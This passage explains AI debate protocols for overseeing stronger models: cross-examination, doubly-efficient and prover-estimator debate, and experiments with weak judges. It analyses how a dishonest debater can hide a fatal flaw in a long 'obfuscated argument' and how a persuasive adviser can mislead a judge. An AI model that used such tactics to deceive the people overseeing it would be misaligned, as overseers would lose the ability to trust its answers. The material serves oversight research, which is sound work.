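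In a small example, side 1 is right if at least two of three facts favour it. A circuit with four gates can work this out. Only fact 1 favours side 1, so the correct answer is no. Debater 1 wants the answer to be yes and writes out a value for every gate.

| Gate | Rule for a yes | Correct value | Debater 1 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Facts 1 and 2 both favour side 1 | No | No |
| B | Fact 1 or fact 2 favours side 1 | Yes | Yes |
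| C | Fact 3 favours side 1 and gate B is yes | No | Yes |
| D (the answer) | Gate A or gate C is yes | No | Yes |

Debater 2 points to gate C. The audience looks up its two inputs, no for fact 3 and yes for gate B, and sees that they can't produce a yes. Debater 2 wins.

Debater 1 could have put the mistake somewhere else, but it had to make one, because if every gate followed correctly from its inputs, the last gate would show the correct answer. The audience doesn't have to look for the mistake or check gate D, which does follow from what debater 1 wrote for gates A and C.

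### How little the audience has to read

The audience reads the number of the gate that debater 2 chose, then the gate's value and its two inputs. Each value is one bit, a single yes or no. The total is therefore at most:

bits read ≤ log₂(number of gates) + 3

For the four-gate circuit, the formula gives five bits, which is worse than reading the three facts. For a circuit with about a million gates, it gives only 23 bits. Debater 1 still has to write out a million values, but the formula counts only what the audience reads.

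Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits that the audience must read. They compare cross-examination with a protocol in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a fact that the audience can check. The audience reads one bit for each layer of the circuit and one more at the end, so this protocol works well when the circuit is shallow. For a circuit with 1,000 layers and a million gates, the audience would read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 under cross-examination.

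They then apply cross-examination to the judging itself. The debaters first hold an ordinary debate, which may be far too long for the audience to read. Debater 1 writes out every step a fast program would take to judge that debate, and debater 2 points to one step it says is wrong. The audience checks only that step, so for any question that debate can efficiently decide, the amount the audience reads grows with the logarithm of the question's size.

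More precisely, the result covers PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each size of question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also proved the converse, that no question outside this class can be judged with so little reading.

The audience can't read much less. Each bit it reads may affect where it looks next, so after ℓ bits it can have ended up in at most 2^ℓ different places. If the answer depends on a million bits of input, as with a light that has a million switches, the audience must be able to reach any of them, so it has to read at least 20 bits. An audience that chooses at random where to look and accepts a one-third chance of error can save at most about three bits.

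The paper's conclusion that a judge needs to read around 20 bits to judge a million-bit question, whatever its complexity, goes too far. That figure is close to the minimum, but the upper limit also depends on the number of logic gates needed to judge the debate. If that number is the cube of the question's size, the limit is 63 bits, which is still very few.

It would be hard to prove that the audience ever needs to read much more than the minimum. A proof that some problem in NP with *n* bits of input requires reading log₂ *n* + 6 bits would also prove that every circuit for that problem needs at least 8*n* gates. As of February 2026, the best proven lower bound of this kind was about 5*n*.

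These results count bits, not the effort of understanding them. Checking one step of a circuit takes only three values and the gate's rule, but a person checking one sentence of a contract may need to read much of the rest. The model also gives debaters unlimited computing power and assumes that everyone knows exactly how each step works.

### When the steps depend on human judgment

Many real tasks include steps with no exact rule, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) represents human judgment as an *oracle*, which answers simple questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The answers can vary, as they would if each question went to a different person. The debaters can predict what people would say, but only the audience can ask people, and it wants to ask them as rarely as possible.

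The best-known methods for checking a single untrusted adviser require an exact description of every step, so they don't work with the box. Two competing debaters can avoid this problem, because the audience only needs to ask the box about the step on which the debaters disagree.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn. The plan is to collect the published studies, discard any with clear flaws and analyse the rest. Debater 1 carries out the plan and debater 2 checks its work. When they come to a particular study, the protocol goes like this:

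1. Debater 1 states the probability that a person would say the study has a clear flaw, for example 75%.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. If the numbers are 0.62 and 0.71, the sum is 1.33 and the result is 0.33.
3. Because 0.33 is below 0.75, debater 1 records the study as flawed and discards it. If the result had been above 0.75, the study would have stayed in.
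4. Debater 2 either lets the debate continue or challenges the 75%.
5. If debater 2 challenges, the audience asks a sample of people about this study and the debate ends. Debater 1 wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75%. Otherwise debater 2 wins.

If debater 2 never challenges, the result that debater 1 reaches at the end of the plan becomes the verdict.

The random numbers solve a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open. Suppose there are 20 borderline studies, each with a 50% chance of staying in. If debater 1 could choose which ones to keep, it could keep exactly those that support its side. Each choice would look reasonable alone, but an honest process would produce that selection only about once in a million tries. When the debaters each supply a number and the two are combined, neither debater can control the result, because it is completely random as long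 as one of the two numbers is.

### What the smoothness condition does

A dishonest debater 1 could also misstate every probability by an amount too small for anyone to detect. Over thousands of steps, these small errors might change the verdict. The protocol therefore works only for tasks that meet a smoothness condition, which mathematicians call a *Lipschitz* condition:

change in the chance of a final yes ≤ *K* × largest change in the probability of any one human answer

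The number *K* measures how sensitive the task is. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, and each recorded answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, one answer will be wrong, so the recorded share of yes answers will hardly change. But if the question is whether an *odd* number of people said yes, the recorded answers will give the wrong result 43% of the time, because each error flips the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that asking for such a statistic is hardly meaningful.

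If the task meets the condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, whichever side it is on. This assumes the original plan would give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable, and with 101 independent debates, the right side would win the majority about 98% of the time.

The honest debater also needs only slightly more computing than carrying out the plan would take, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power. This improves on the 2018 model, in which the honest debater might have had to search through every possible solution. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the protocol *doubly efficient* because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the audience.

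For a fixed *K*, the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the task, but it can be large. With *K* = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, and debater 1's probability must be within about 0.17 percentage points of the share in the sample. The formula is meant to make the proof work, and a version that the researchers checked by computer uses different constants. But the number of answers also grows with the square of *K*, so the protocol is useful only for tasks that aren't very sensitive to individual judgments.

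The protocol can't correct mistakes that people make consistently. If 90% of people would see a flaw in a sound study, then 90% is the winning answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the oracle is wrong about some questions. They also assume that the debaters can predict human answers very accurately, and that people could check the whole argument given enough time. In one version, debater 1 comes up with the plan itself but must then justify it in steps that people could check.

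Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine what else the debaters convey to the audience, because a debater can often choose among several ways of winning.

### Does every bad argument have a refutation?

All these protocols assume that the opponent can state what is wrong with a bad argument. For a circuit, a flaw must exist, because a wrong answer means that at least one gate is wrong. Finding that gate may still be too hard for a real debater, as the next section discusses. For arguments in ordinary language, we can only assume that a refutation exists.

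Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, examined this question in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. He started from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that if a plan would be terrible by human standards, it must be possible to explain to people why. Demski calls such an explanation a *defeater*. But an AI system trained to produce defeaters could also learn to argue convincingly against good plans. He therefore also assumed that "defeaters have defeaters", meaning that somebody can explain what is wrong with a bad objection, or with a bad reply to a good one.

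The PSPACE theorem assumes an audience that makes no mistakes and only lacks time. Demski imagines an audience that is asked to approve a delivery route and accepts any route described as "democratic" or "peaceful" without checking its length. A single adviser could exploit this, so having one wouldn't even give the audience the power of NP. A second debater can point out the trick, but then the extra turns go into correcting the audience's errors instead of solving harder problems. Debate therefore has a more modest role here than in the theorem.

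Demski also doubted that an audience should believe claims about huge calculations just because nobody has challenged them. Barnes and colleagues had told their audience to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. They argued that this assumption doesn't have to be true. If an honest debater beats every dishonest one when the audience judges this way, honesty is the best strategy, no matter how the audience would judge two liars. But they hadn't worked out how the assumption would affect AI training, which may begin with two poor debaters.

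### Should a debater gain from conceding?

In a zero-sum debate, a losing debater risks nothing by trying a dishonest reply. Demski proposed a different scoring system to make conceding more attractive. The audience judges each statement as it is made. If a statement seems to defeat the previous one, the debater who made it gains one point and the opponent loses two, while a debater who concedes scores zero.

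In his example, someone finds a $100 bill and asks what to do with it. Debater 1 suggests buying a kitten. Debater 2 objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests buying doughnuts for colleagues instead. Debater 2 gains one point and debater 1 loses two. Debater 1 replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, so debater 1 gains one point and debater 2 loses two. Debater 2 concedes, and both finish on −1.

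The penalty has to be larger than the reward because the debate may stop at any time. Suppose it stops after each statement with probability *p*, and the opponent will refute a dishonest reply if it gets the chance. The expected gain from a dishonest reply is then:

1 − penalty × (1 − *p*)

With a penalty of one point, this equals *p*, so a debater always gains a little by lying. With a penalty of two, it equals 2*p* − 1, which is negative when the debate is more likely to continue than to stop. If both debaters expect honesty, each does best to be honest and to concede when it has no honest objection.

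But the same penalty can discourage honest objections. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Demski's post that debater 1 could open with a false argument. If debater 2 objects honestly, debater 1 may give a false but convincing reply, and debater 2 loses two points. The objection is worth making only if the chance of such a reply succeeding is below one half. Otherwise debater 2 concedes and the false argument stands. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem and called the one-half requirement "a pretty high bar". The audience couldn't detect the problem, because an honest debate under these rules also ends with a quick concession.

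Vojtěch Kovařík had already argued for keeping debates strictly zero-sum. Suppose a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5% but create a 10% chance of confusing the audience. The debater will speak up if confusion means a draw, but will keep quiet if it means that both debaters lose. Any scoring system that gives debaters a common interest can discourage them from speaking up, as it did when Dickson and colleagues' debaters both preferred silence to a gamble.

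Zero-sum scoring doesn't remove the difficulty, however. Shah argued that honesty is the only equilibrium if dishonest replies always run out before the debate ends, because the honest debater then has the last word. But if every honest argument has a convincing false reply, and every false reply has an honest answer, the debaters can go back and forth until time runs out, and whoever speaks last wins. Shah argued that no scoring system based on the audience's judgments can then make honesty the only equilibrium, because honest and dishonest statements look the same to the players.

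Demski conceded that he had given little reason to prefer his scoring system. He guessed that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to any claim, but replies to honest claims would be much harder to find. Honesty would then have an advantage during training, though not necessarily against debaters clever enough to find those replies.

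## What if the honest side cannot find the flaw?

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. Barnes and Christiano (2020) reported in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters could exploit this, and said they had found no rule to prevent it.

The problem came up in the OpenAI project in which Barnes and colleagues developed cross-examination. People who knew physics debated physics problems in front of online workers who didn't. To qualify as a judge, a worker had to answer all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong. Whenever a dishonest tactic worked, the team changed the rules. For example, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question, so the team eventually made debaters give up part of their score to choose which claim to pursue. One tactic still worked after all the changes: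 making a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this an *obfuscated argument*.

The evidence for this problem is informal. Barnes told Filan (2021) in an interview that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. The team published example arguments for three physics problems but no success rates, and it hadn't systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws.

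### How to hide a flaw from yourself

Barnes and Christiano use RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is not prime, to illustrate the problem. Fast tests can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is actually 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13.

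A dishonest debater who says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors can choose a number X and make two claims, that there are no prime factors below X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false but not which. Anyone who could always tell which claim to attack could repeat this step until they found a factor, and RSA encryption relies on factoring such numbers being impractical.

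The same trick works in logic for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a claim A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The debater then splits each assertion in the same way, using two more uncertain claims, B and C.

| Claim | When it is false |
|---|---|
| If B, then A | A is false and B is true |
| If "if B, then A", then A | A is false and B is false |
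| If C, then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is true |
| If "if C, then 'if A, then F'", then "if A, then F" | A is true and C is false |

Exactly one of the four claims is false, and each is equally likely to be false. After 20 rounds of splitting, there would be more than a million claims, and still only one would be false. The dishonest debater doesn't know which one it is either, so cross-examination can't reveal it.

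In the physics debates, the dishonest debater chose sub-claims that an honest debater might make. Each sub-claim was probably true if the debater's answer was right, and had about an even chance of being true if that answer was wrong. After enough steps, the debater either was defending a true claim or had assumed enough false ones to make the wrong answer easy to support.

### Why the audience can't just distrust long arguments

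Honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. Barnes and Christiano laid out honest arguments for two of the physics problems, and each had around 30 claims before it was half finished. The audience often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and the audience has time to check 100 of them at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the audience has a 10% chance of finding it. The other 90% of the time, it sees 100 correct steps, one debater who says the argument is sound and another who says there must be a mistake somewhere. It would see the same thing if the argument were sound and the critic were lying.

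The debaters could hold a separate debate about whether the argument looks suspicious. But an expert's suspicion may be hard to justify to a layperson if it comes from having solved many similar problems and feeling that this approach is messy. Barnes told Filan something similar about AI systems: if a system relies on a rule of thumb because it worked throughout the training data, the audience can't check that it did without going through the data.

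### Why this undermines the earlier guarantees

The proofs that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, and any problem in NEXP if cross-examination is added, assume that the honest debater can always find the flawed step, however much computing that takes. According to Barnes and Christiano, if the debaters can run only fast programs, the audience can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins. The debaters must therefore be able to write out the whole proof.

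Doubly-efficient debate avoids hidden flaws by having a debater go through the whole of an argument that people can judge. This is a serious restriction, because an AI system may reach an answer by a short route that people can't follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that the version people can judge may be far too long for the system to produce. The debaters can then explore only part of it, and obfuscation becomes possible again.

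### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in June 2025 to deal with this. Debater 2 no longer has to find the mistake, only to say how likely each sub-claim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Debater 1 answers a yes-or-no question, and debater 2 estimates the probability that the answer is yes.
2. Debater 1 says whether this estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the question into sub-claims.
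3. Debater 2 gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A trusted random draw from those probabilities makes each sub-claim true or false, and the audience works out what this implies for the original question. Debater 1 gains if the result differs from debater 2's earlier estimate in the direction debater 1 predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
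5. Debater 1 picks a sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so a debater who catches a late inconsistency gains more than they lost in earlier rounds. Debater 1 also gets a small opening reward if a random draw from debater 2's first estimate matches debater 1's answer.

Suppose debater 1 defends a false claim with ten sub-claims, all of which have to be true. One is false, but neither debater knows which. Debater 2 gives the main claim a probability of 0, and says that exactly one sub-claim is false, with all ten equally likely. These estimates are consistent with each other, so debater 1 gains nothing in step 4. Each sub-claim has a 90% probability of being true, and debater 1 now has to say whether that is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.1 nine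 times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

average gain = 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Saying "too high" also gains debater 1 nothing on average. Debater 1 can expect to gain only if it knows more about where the flaw is than debater 2's probabilities reflect.

In code review, a reviewer who can't find a bug can still say that the code probably has one. The author then has to supply enough tests to make the code credible even if some of them are unreliable.

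### When doubt is too cheap

An honest debater 1 faces the opposite risk, that debater 2 will cast doubt on a sound argument. Suppose everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of 99 published papers support it. Debater 1 truthfully says that 66 do. With one round of splitting and stakes that grow by a factor of four, debater 1's opening reward is 1/16 if debater 2 is honest.

To deny the conclusion consistently, debater 2 must say that at least 17 of the 66 papers don't support the claim, which would leave only 49 that do. If it spreads this doubt evenly, it gives each paper a 49/66, or 74%, probability of supporting the claim. Debater 1 can then pick any paper, say that 74% is too low, and gain 0.26 when a human confirms that the paper supports the claim, so debater 2 loses far more than the 0.06 it saved.

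But if only 50 papers support the claim, debater 2 needs to doubt just one. It can give each paper a probability of 98%. Debater 1 then gains only 0.02 in the last round, so debater 2 does better by lying than by being honest.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule out such cases with a condition called *ρ-stability*. Suppose each sub-claim's answer changes with probability at most ε. However the changes are related to each other, the split is ρ-stable if:

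probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

With 66 papers, ρ is 66/17, or about 4, so a 1% chance of error in each paper can produce at most about a 4% chance of a wrong conclusion. With 50 papers, ρ is 50, so the same error rate could make the conclusion wrong half the time.

The first version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which led to an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each sub-claim taken alone, as above.

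### What the guarantee covers

The theorem has two parts. First, if debater 1 can split the question into stable sub-claims and answer all of them, it can secure a minimum average payoff whatever debater 2 does. Second, for any strategy debater 1 adopts, some debater 2 with only moderately more computing keeps debater 1's average payoff roughly proportional to how often debater 1 answers correctly. Debater 1 therefore answers nearly all questions correctly in every leader-follower equilibrium where it is the leader.

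This requires the conditions to hold for almost every question. With ρ = 4 and three rounds of splitting, guaranteeing at least 95% correct answers means each condition can fail on at most one question in 25,600.

The guarantee holds on average because debater 2's probabilities only have to look right across many questions, and they may be badly wrong on a particular one. Debater 1 must be the leader because the proof builds debater 2's strategy as a reply to a fixed debater 1. The proof starts with equal probabilities and corrects them each time debater 1 could tell them apart from the truth, until debater 1 no longer can. Nobody could run this procedure, since it uses the true answers, so the proof shows that a suitable debater 2 exists, but training would still have to find it.

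The computation debater 2 needs also grows steeply with the number of sub-claims in each round. The bound contains a factor of 2 to the power of three times that number, which is 64 for two sub-claims, about a billion for ten, and impractically large for 99 papers.

If debater 1 knows the right answer but has no stable argument for it, the protocol rejects the answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, and developers could detect it from debater 1's low average payoff. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists other open problems: debater 1 has to estimate probabilities accurately to know which sub-claim to pick, and debater 2 can no longer answer an argument with a counterargument.

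### Object to the argument, or check part of it

In 2026, Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Debater 2 doesn't have to estimate whether any sub-claim is true:

1. Debater 1 answers the question, splits it into sub-claims and says which of them are true. Under a rule that everybody accepted beforehand, such as a majority vote, these must imply its answer.
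2. If debater 2 shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, debater 1 loses.
3. Otherwise debater 2 draws one sub-claim at random, and debater 1 defends its answer to that sub-claim in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, *d*, a human judges the last sub-claim. Debater 1 wins if its answer matches the human's.

Suppose debater 1 says that 66 of the 99 papers support the claim, when in fact most don't. At most 49 support it, so at least 17 of the 66 don't. Even if debater 2 hasn't read any of the papers, it can draw one of the 66 at random and have at least a 17/66 chance, or about one in four, of picking one that debater 1 has misrepresented.

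If debater 1 instead says that 50 papers support the claim, it may have misrepresented only one. A random draw will pick that paper only 2% of the time, so debater 2 should object.

| Papers that debater 1 says support the claim | Fewest it must have misrepresented if the conclusion is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
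| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With a limit of 4, debater 1 has to say that at least 66 papers support the claim, so a liar must misrepresent at least 17. But an honest debater can also lose because of the limit. If 60 papers actually support the claim, the sensitivity is 60/11, or about 5.5, and debater 1 loses although it is right. To win, it would have to find a different argument or persuade the organisers to raise the limit.

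### Measuring sensitivity

The last column comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input a program must read to answer a question about it. According to *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026), work published in 2013 and 2016 introduced fractional block sensitivity.

A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed, would change the conclusion. Suppose each sub-claim has a weight of zero or more, and the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the smallest possible total weight. When debater 1 claims 66 papers, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of them. A weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 is therefore enough, for a total of 66/17.

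Fractional block sensitivity also describes a zero-sum game of hide-and-seek. A liar chooses which answers to falsify, with enough of them to change the conclusion. A checker looks at one answer and wins if it is false. If both play optimally, the checker's chance of winning is 1 divided by the fractional block sensitivity. With 66 papers, the liar's best strategy is to falsify 17 at random, and the checker's is to look at one of the 66 at random.

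A split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the correct answers is at most ρ, so both protocols cover the same problems.

Debater 2 divides the weights by their total and uses the results as its sampling probabilities. The weights are easy to find for a majority vote, because the papers claimed by debater 1 are all interchangeable. For a less regular rule, debater 2 has to solve an optimisation problem that may have a separate condition for every sensitive block, and there can be a huge number of such blocks.

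### Why a wrong answer gets caught

Suppose debater 1's answer is wrong and its split passes the sensitivity test. Correct answers to all the sub-claims would lead to the right conclusion, so correcting the wrong ones would change debater 1's conclusion. The wrong ones therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. The total weight of all the sub-claims is at most ρ, so debater 2 draws a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

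Debater 1 now has to defend a wrong answer to that sub-claim, so the same reasoning applies in the next round. After *d* rounds:

P(debater 1 loses) ≥ (1/ρ) × (1/ρ) × … × (1/ρ) = ρ⁻ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a wrong answer. Running 64 debates raises that chance to at least 63%, and running 293 raises it to at least 99%. By the theorem, about ρᵈ × log *n* debates are enough for a question of size *n*, where the log *n* factor accounts for the extra repetitions. Each debate ends with one human judgment, whereas checking the whole argument would take 99 × 99 × 99 = 970,299 judgments.

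The saving depends on keeping both ρ and the number of rounds small. With a limit of 6, the basic number of debates would rise from 64 to 216. With a limit of 4 but ten rounds, it would be about a million.

The calculation also treats human judgments as correct by definition, so an honest debater 1 never loses and the audience can reject an answer after a single loss. If people misjudged one sub-claim in 100, an honest debater 1 would lose at least one of the 293 debates about 95% of the time. The audience would then have to compare loss rates, about 1% for an honest debater 1 and at least 2.5% for a dishonest one, which would take many more debates.

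### Why honesty becomes a dominant strategy

If a suitable argument exists and debater 1 can answer its sub-claims, debater 1 wins every debate by playing honestly, whatever debater 2 does. If debater 1's answer is wrong, debater 2 will almost certainly catch the error after enough repetitions by following the prescribed test and sampling probabilities, whatever debater 1 does.

The new guarantee also applies to each question separately. Li and colleagues showed that a different protocol could avoid an average-case analysis without covering fewer problems. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had written that they believed such an analysis was necessary.

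However, debater 2's honest strategy requires no knowledge of the subject. Once debater 1 has stated its sub-claims, a computer program could test their sensitivity and pick one at random. The protocol therefore gets its guarantee without using debater 2's ability to work on the same problems as debater 1. Li and colleagues leave open whether a better protocol could use that ability.

### Why no protocol can do much better

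Li and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. They treat the audience and an honest debater 2 as a single checker that can see debater 1's whole argument and question debater 1 freely. The checker can look up human judgments only one at a time. Suppose the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every step and all the final sub-claims are different. To reach the right conclusion with an error rate of at most δ, the checker needs at least this many judgments:

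number of judgments ≥ (1 − 2δ) × ρᵈ

For ρ = 4, three rounds and a 10% error rate, the minimum is 52.

The reason is clearest in a one-round debate where 50 papers are said to support a claim. Either all 50 do, or one of them, chosen at random, doesn't. If one doesn't, a checker who looks up *m* papers has only an *m*/50 chance of finding it. Debater 1's statements don't help the checker, because they can be the same in both cases. In longer arguments, a liar can spread errors in the same way at every level.

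The bound counts both the judgments debater 2 looks up and those the audience asks for. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one judgment from the audience in this setting, but the debaters would still have to work through all 970,299 final sub-claims.

### Chains in which every link matters

The protocol doesn't help with long chains of reasoning in which a single mistake is fatal. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 steps all being correct, its fractional block sensitivity is 1,000, and a random check may have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single flaw.

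Repeatedly halving the chain doesn't avoid this. Each split has a sensitivity of only 2, but it takes ten rounds to reach a single step, and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Halving worked in the earlier debate about counting primes because debater 2 always knew which half contained the mistake, but it doesn't help a debater who has to guess.

Many correct mathematical proofs have this form, and so do the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and use debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence. They present this as an optimistic hope, since it requires that every relevant problem can be divided this way.

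Another option is redundancy. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This makes a conclusion less sensitive to one person's slip, but it doesn't help if everybody makes the same mistake.

### Looking inside the black box

All these protocols treat human judgment as a black box, and the lower bound depends on this. If a liar could change one answer without affecting any other, the only way to detect the change would be to ask that question.

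A fast checker that has an exact description of every step of a computation can verify the answer to any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single untrusted adviser. This theorem, known as IP = PSPACE, no longer holds when the steps include calls to a black box, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in their work on doubly-efficient debate.

Chen and colleagues looked for conditions under which a single adviser would still be enough. One is that the conclusion stays the same when a small share of the black box's answers change, so the checker only needs to test a sample. Li and colleagues note that this is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity. In the example with 66 supporting papers, Chen and colleagues' condition corresponds to sampling from all 99 papers instead of the 66, which finds a false answer at least 17% of the time instead of 26%.

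The other condition is that the black box's answers follow a polynomial of low degree. In the simplest case, they lie on a straight line when plotted on a graph. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so anyone who changes one answer and keeps the line straight has to change nearly all the others. A single check at a random point will then almost certainly expose the false line. Chen and colleagues use the more general version, and their checker needs only one call to the black box even if every step of the reasoning matters. Their proof assumes that the adviser has limited computing power.

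A database can be converted into this form, but nobody knows how to convert human judgment. Li and colleagues think it implausible that the methods behind IP = PSPACE could be adapted, because somebody would essentially have to read the code that produces people's judgments. They leave open whether a weaker assumption about how those judgments fit together would be enough.

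## Do trained debaters and real judges behave as the models predict?

The proofs about AI debate assume that people judge the last small step correctly and that debaters find good arguments when they exist. Experiments replace these idealised players with real people and language models. Most compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and often takes questions from the judge.

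### Does the right answer have an advantage?

Irving and colleagues ran the first test in 2018. Their judge was a program that had learned to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was right 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose six pixels, compared with 59.4% when the six were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The debaters could not lie about a pixel, so the experiment tested how they select evidence, not whether lying is hard. It also did not compare debate with advice from a single adviser.

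Researchers then turned to multiple-choice questions about long stories. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer them. In later studies the judge couldn't read the story, but the debaters could quote from it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) used human debaters, and judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for judges without help.

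These set-ups favoured debate in two ways. The debaters could supply evidence the judge lacked, much like the verifiable claims in the economic models. The experimenters also made the single adviser defend a wrong answer half the time, so a judge who believed the adviser would do no better than chance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the errors in Michael and colleagues' consultancies to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

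*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) included tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate still beat consultancy there, but it didn't consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

### When does a critic help a weaker judge?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages. The judge saw the whole problem, and the single adviser defended the answer it had worked out itself. In the debates, one copy of a model solved the problem, a second copy said whether it agreed, and the two argued for two rounds. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was right. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, with competition mathematics added later.

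The table shows debate's gains in percentage points. The first two gain columns compare debate with a full consultancy, and the last compares it with a judge who reads only the problem and the proposed solution.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Gain in accuracy over consultancy | Gain in macro-F1 over reading the solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 10.8 | 18.7 |
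| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 10.9 | 15.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 7.6 | 17.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 15.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 6.4 | 5.0 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 3.4 | 1.5 | −5.0 |

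*Macro-F1* scores the judge separately on right and wrong solutions and averages the two scores. The score for right solutions combines the share of them that the judge approves with the share of its approvals that are correct. The score for wrong solutions does the same with rejections. If 60% of solutions are right, a judge who approves everything is 60% accurate but scores 0.75 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.375. A judge who tosses a coin is less accurate, at 50%, but has a higher macro-F1 of about 0.495.

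A single adviser makes judges more willing to approve. Macro-F1 penalises this heavily, so it could favour debate even if the debates contained no useful information. After a reader raised this objection, the team calculated what random judges with the same approval rates would score. For the stronger Qwen pair on code, the difference was only about one point, so this bias explains little of the 14-point gain. On mathematics, though, the same pair's gain shrinks from 15.5 points to 2.5 when measured by accuracy.

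On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge did about as well reading the solution alone (last column) as it did with debate, and the weakest judge did better alone. Part of debate's lead over consultancy on these problems came from a persuasive adviser making the judge do worse.

Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the criticism instead of just summarising it. Neither condition held in the two code pairs that gained nothing, so the debaters' skill was a problem as well as the judge's checking. But the original paper had only five pairs, too few to establish a general rule.

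The critic was also free to agree with the solution, and both debaters could win. The results therefore show that a competent second opinion helps, but they don't test a zero-sum debate, where one debater has to attack the solution even when it is correct.

### Do people judge better than models?

In their 2026 experiment on little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues recruited non-experts online and had each read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic.

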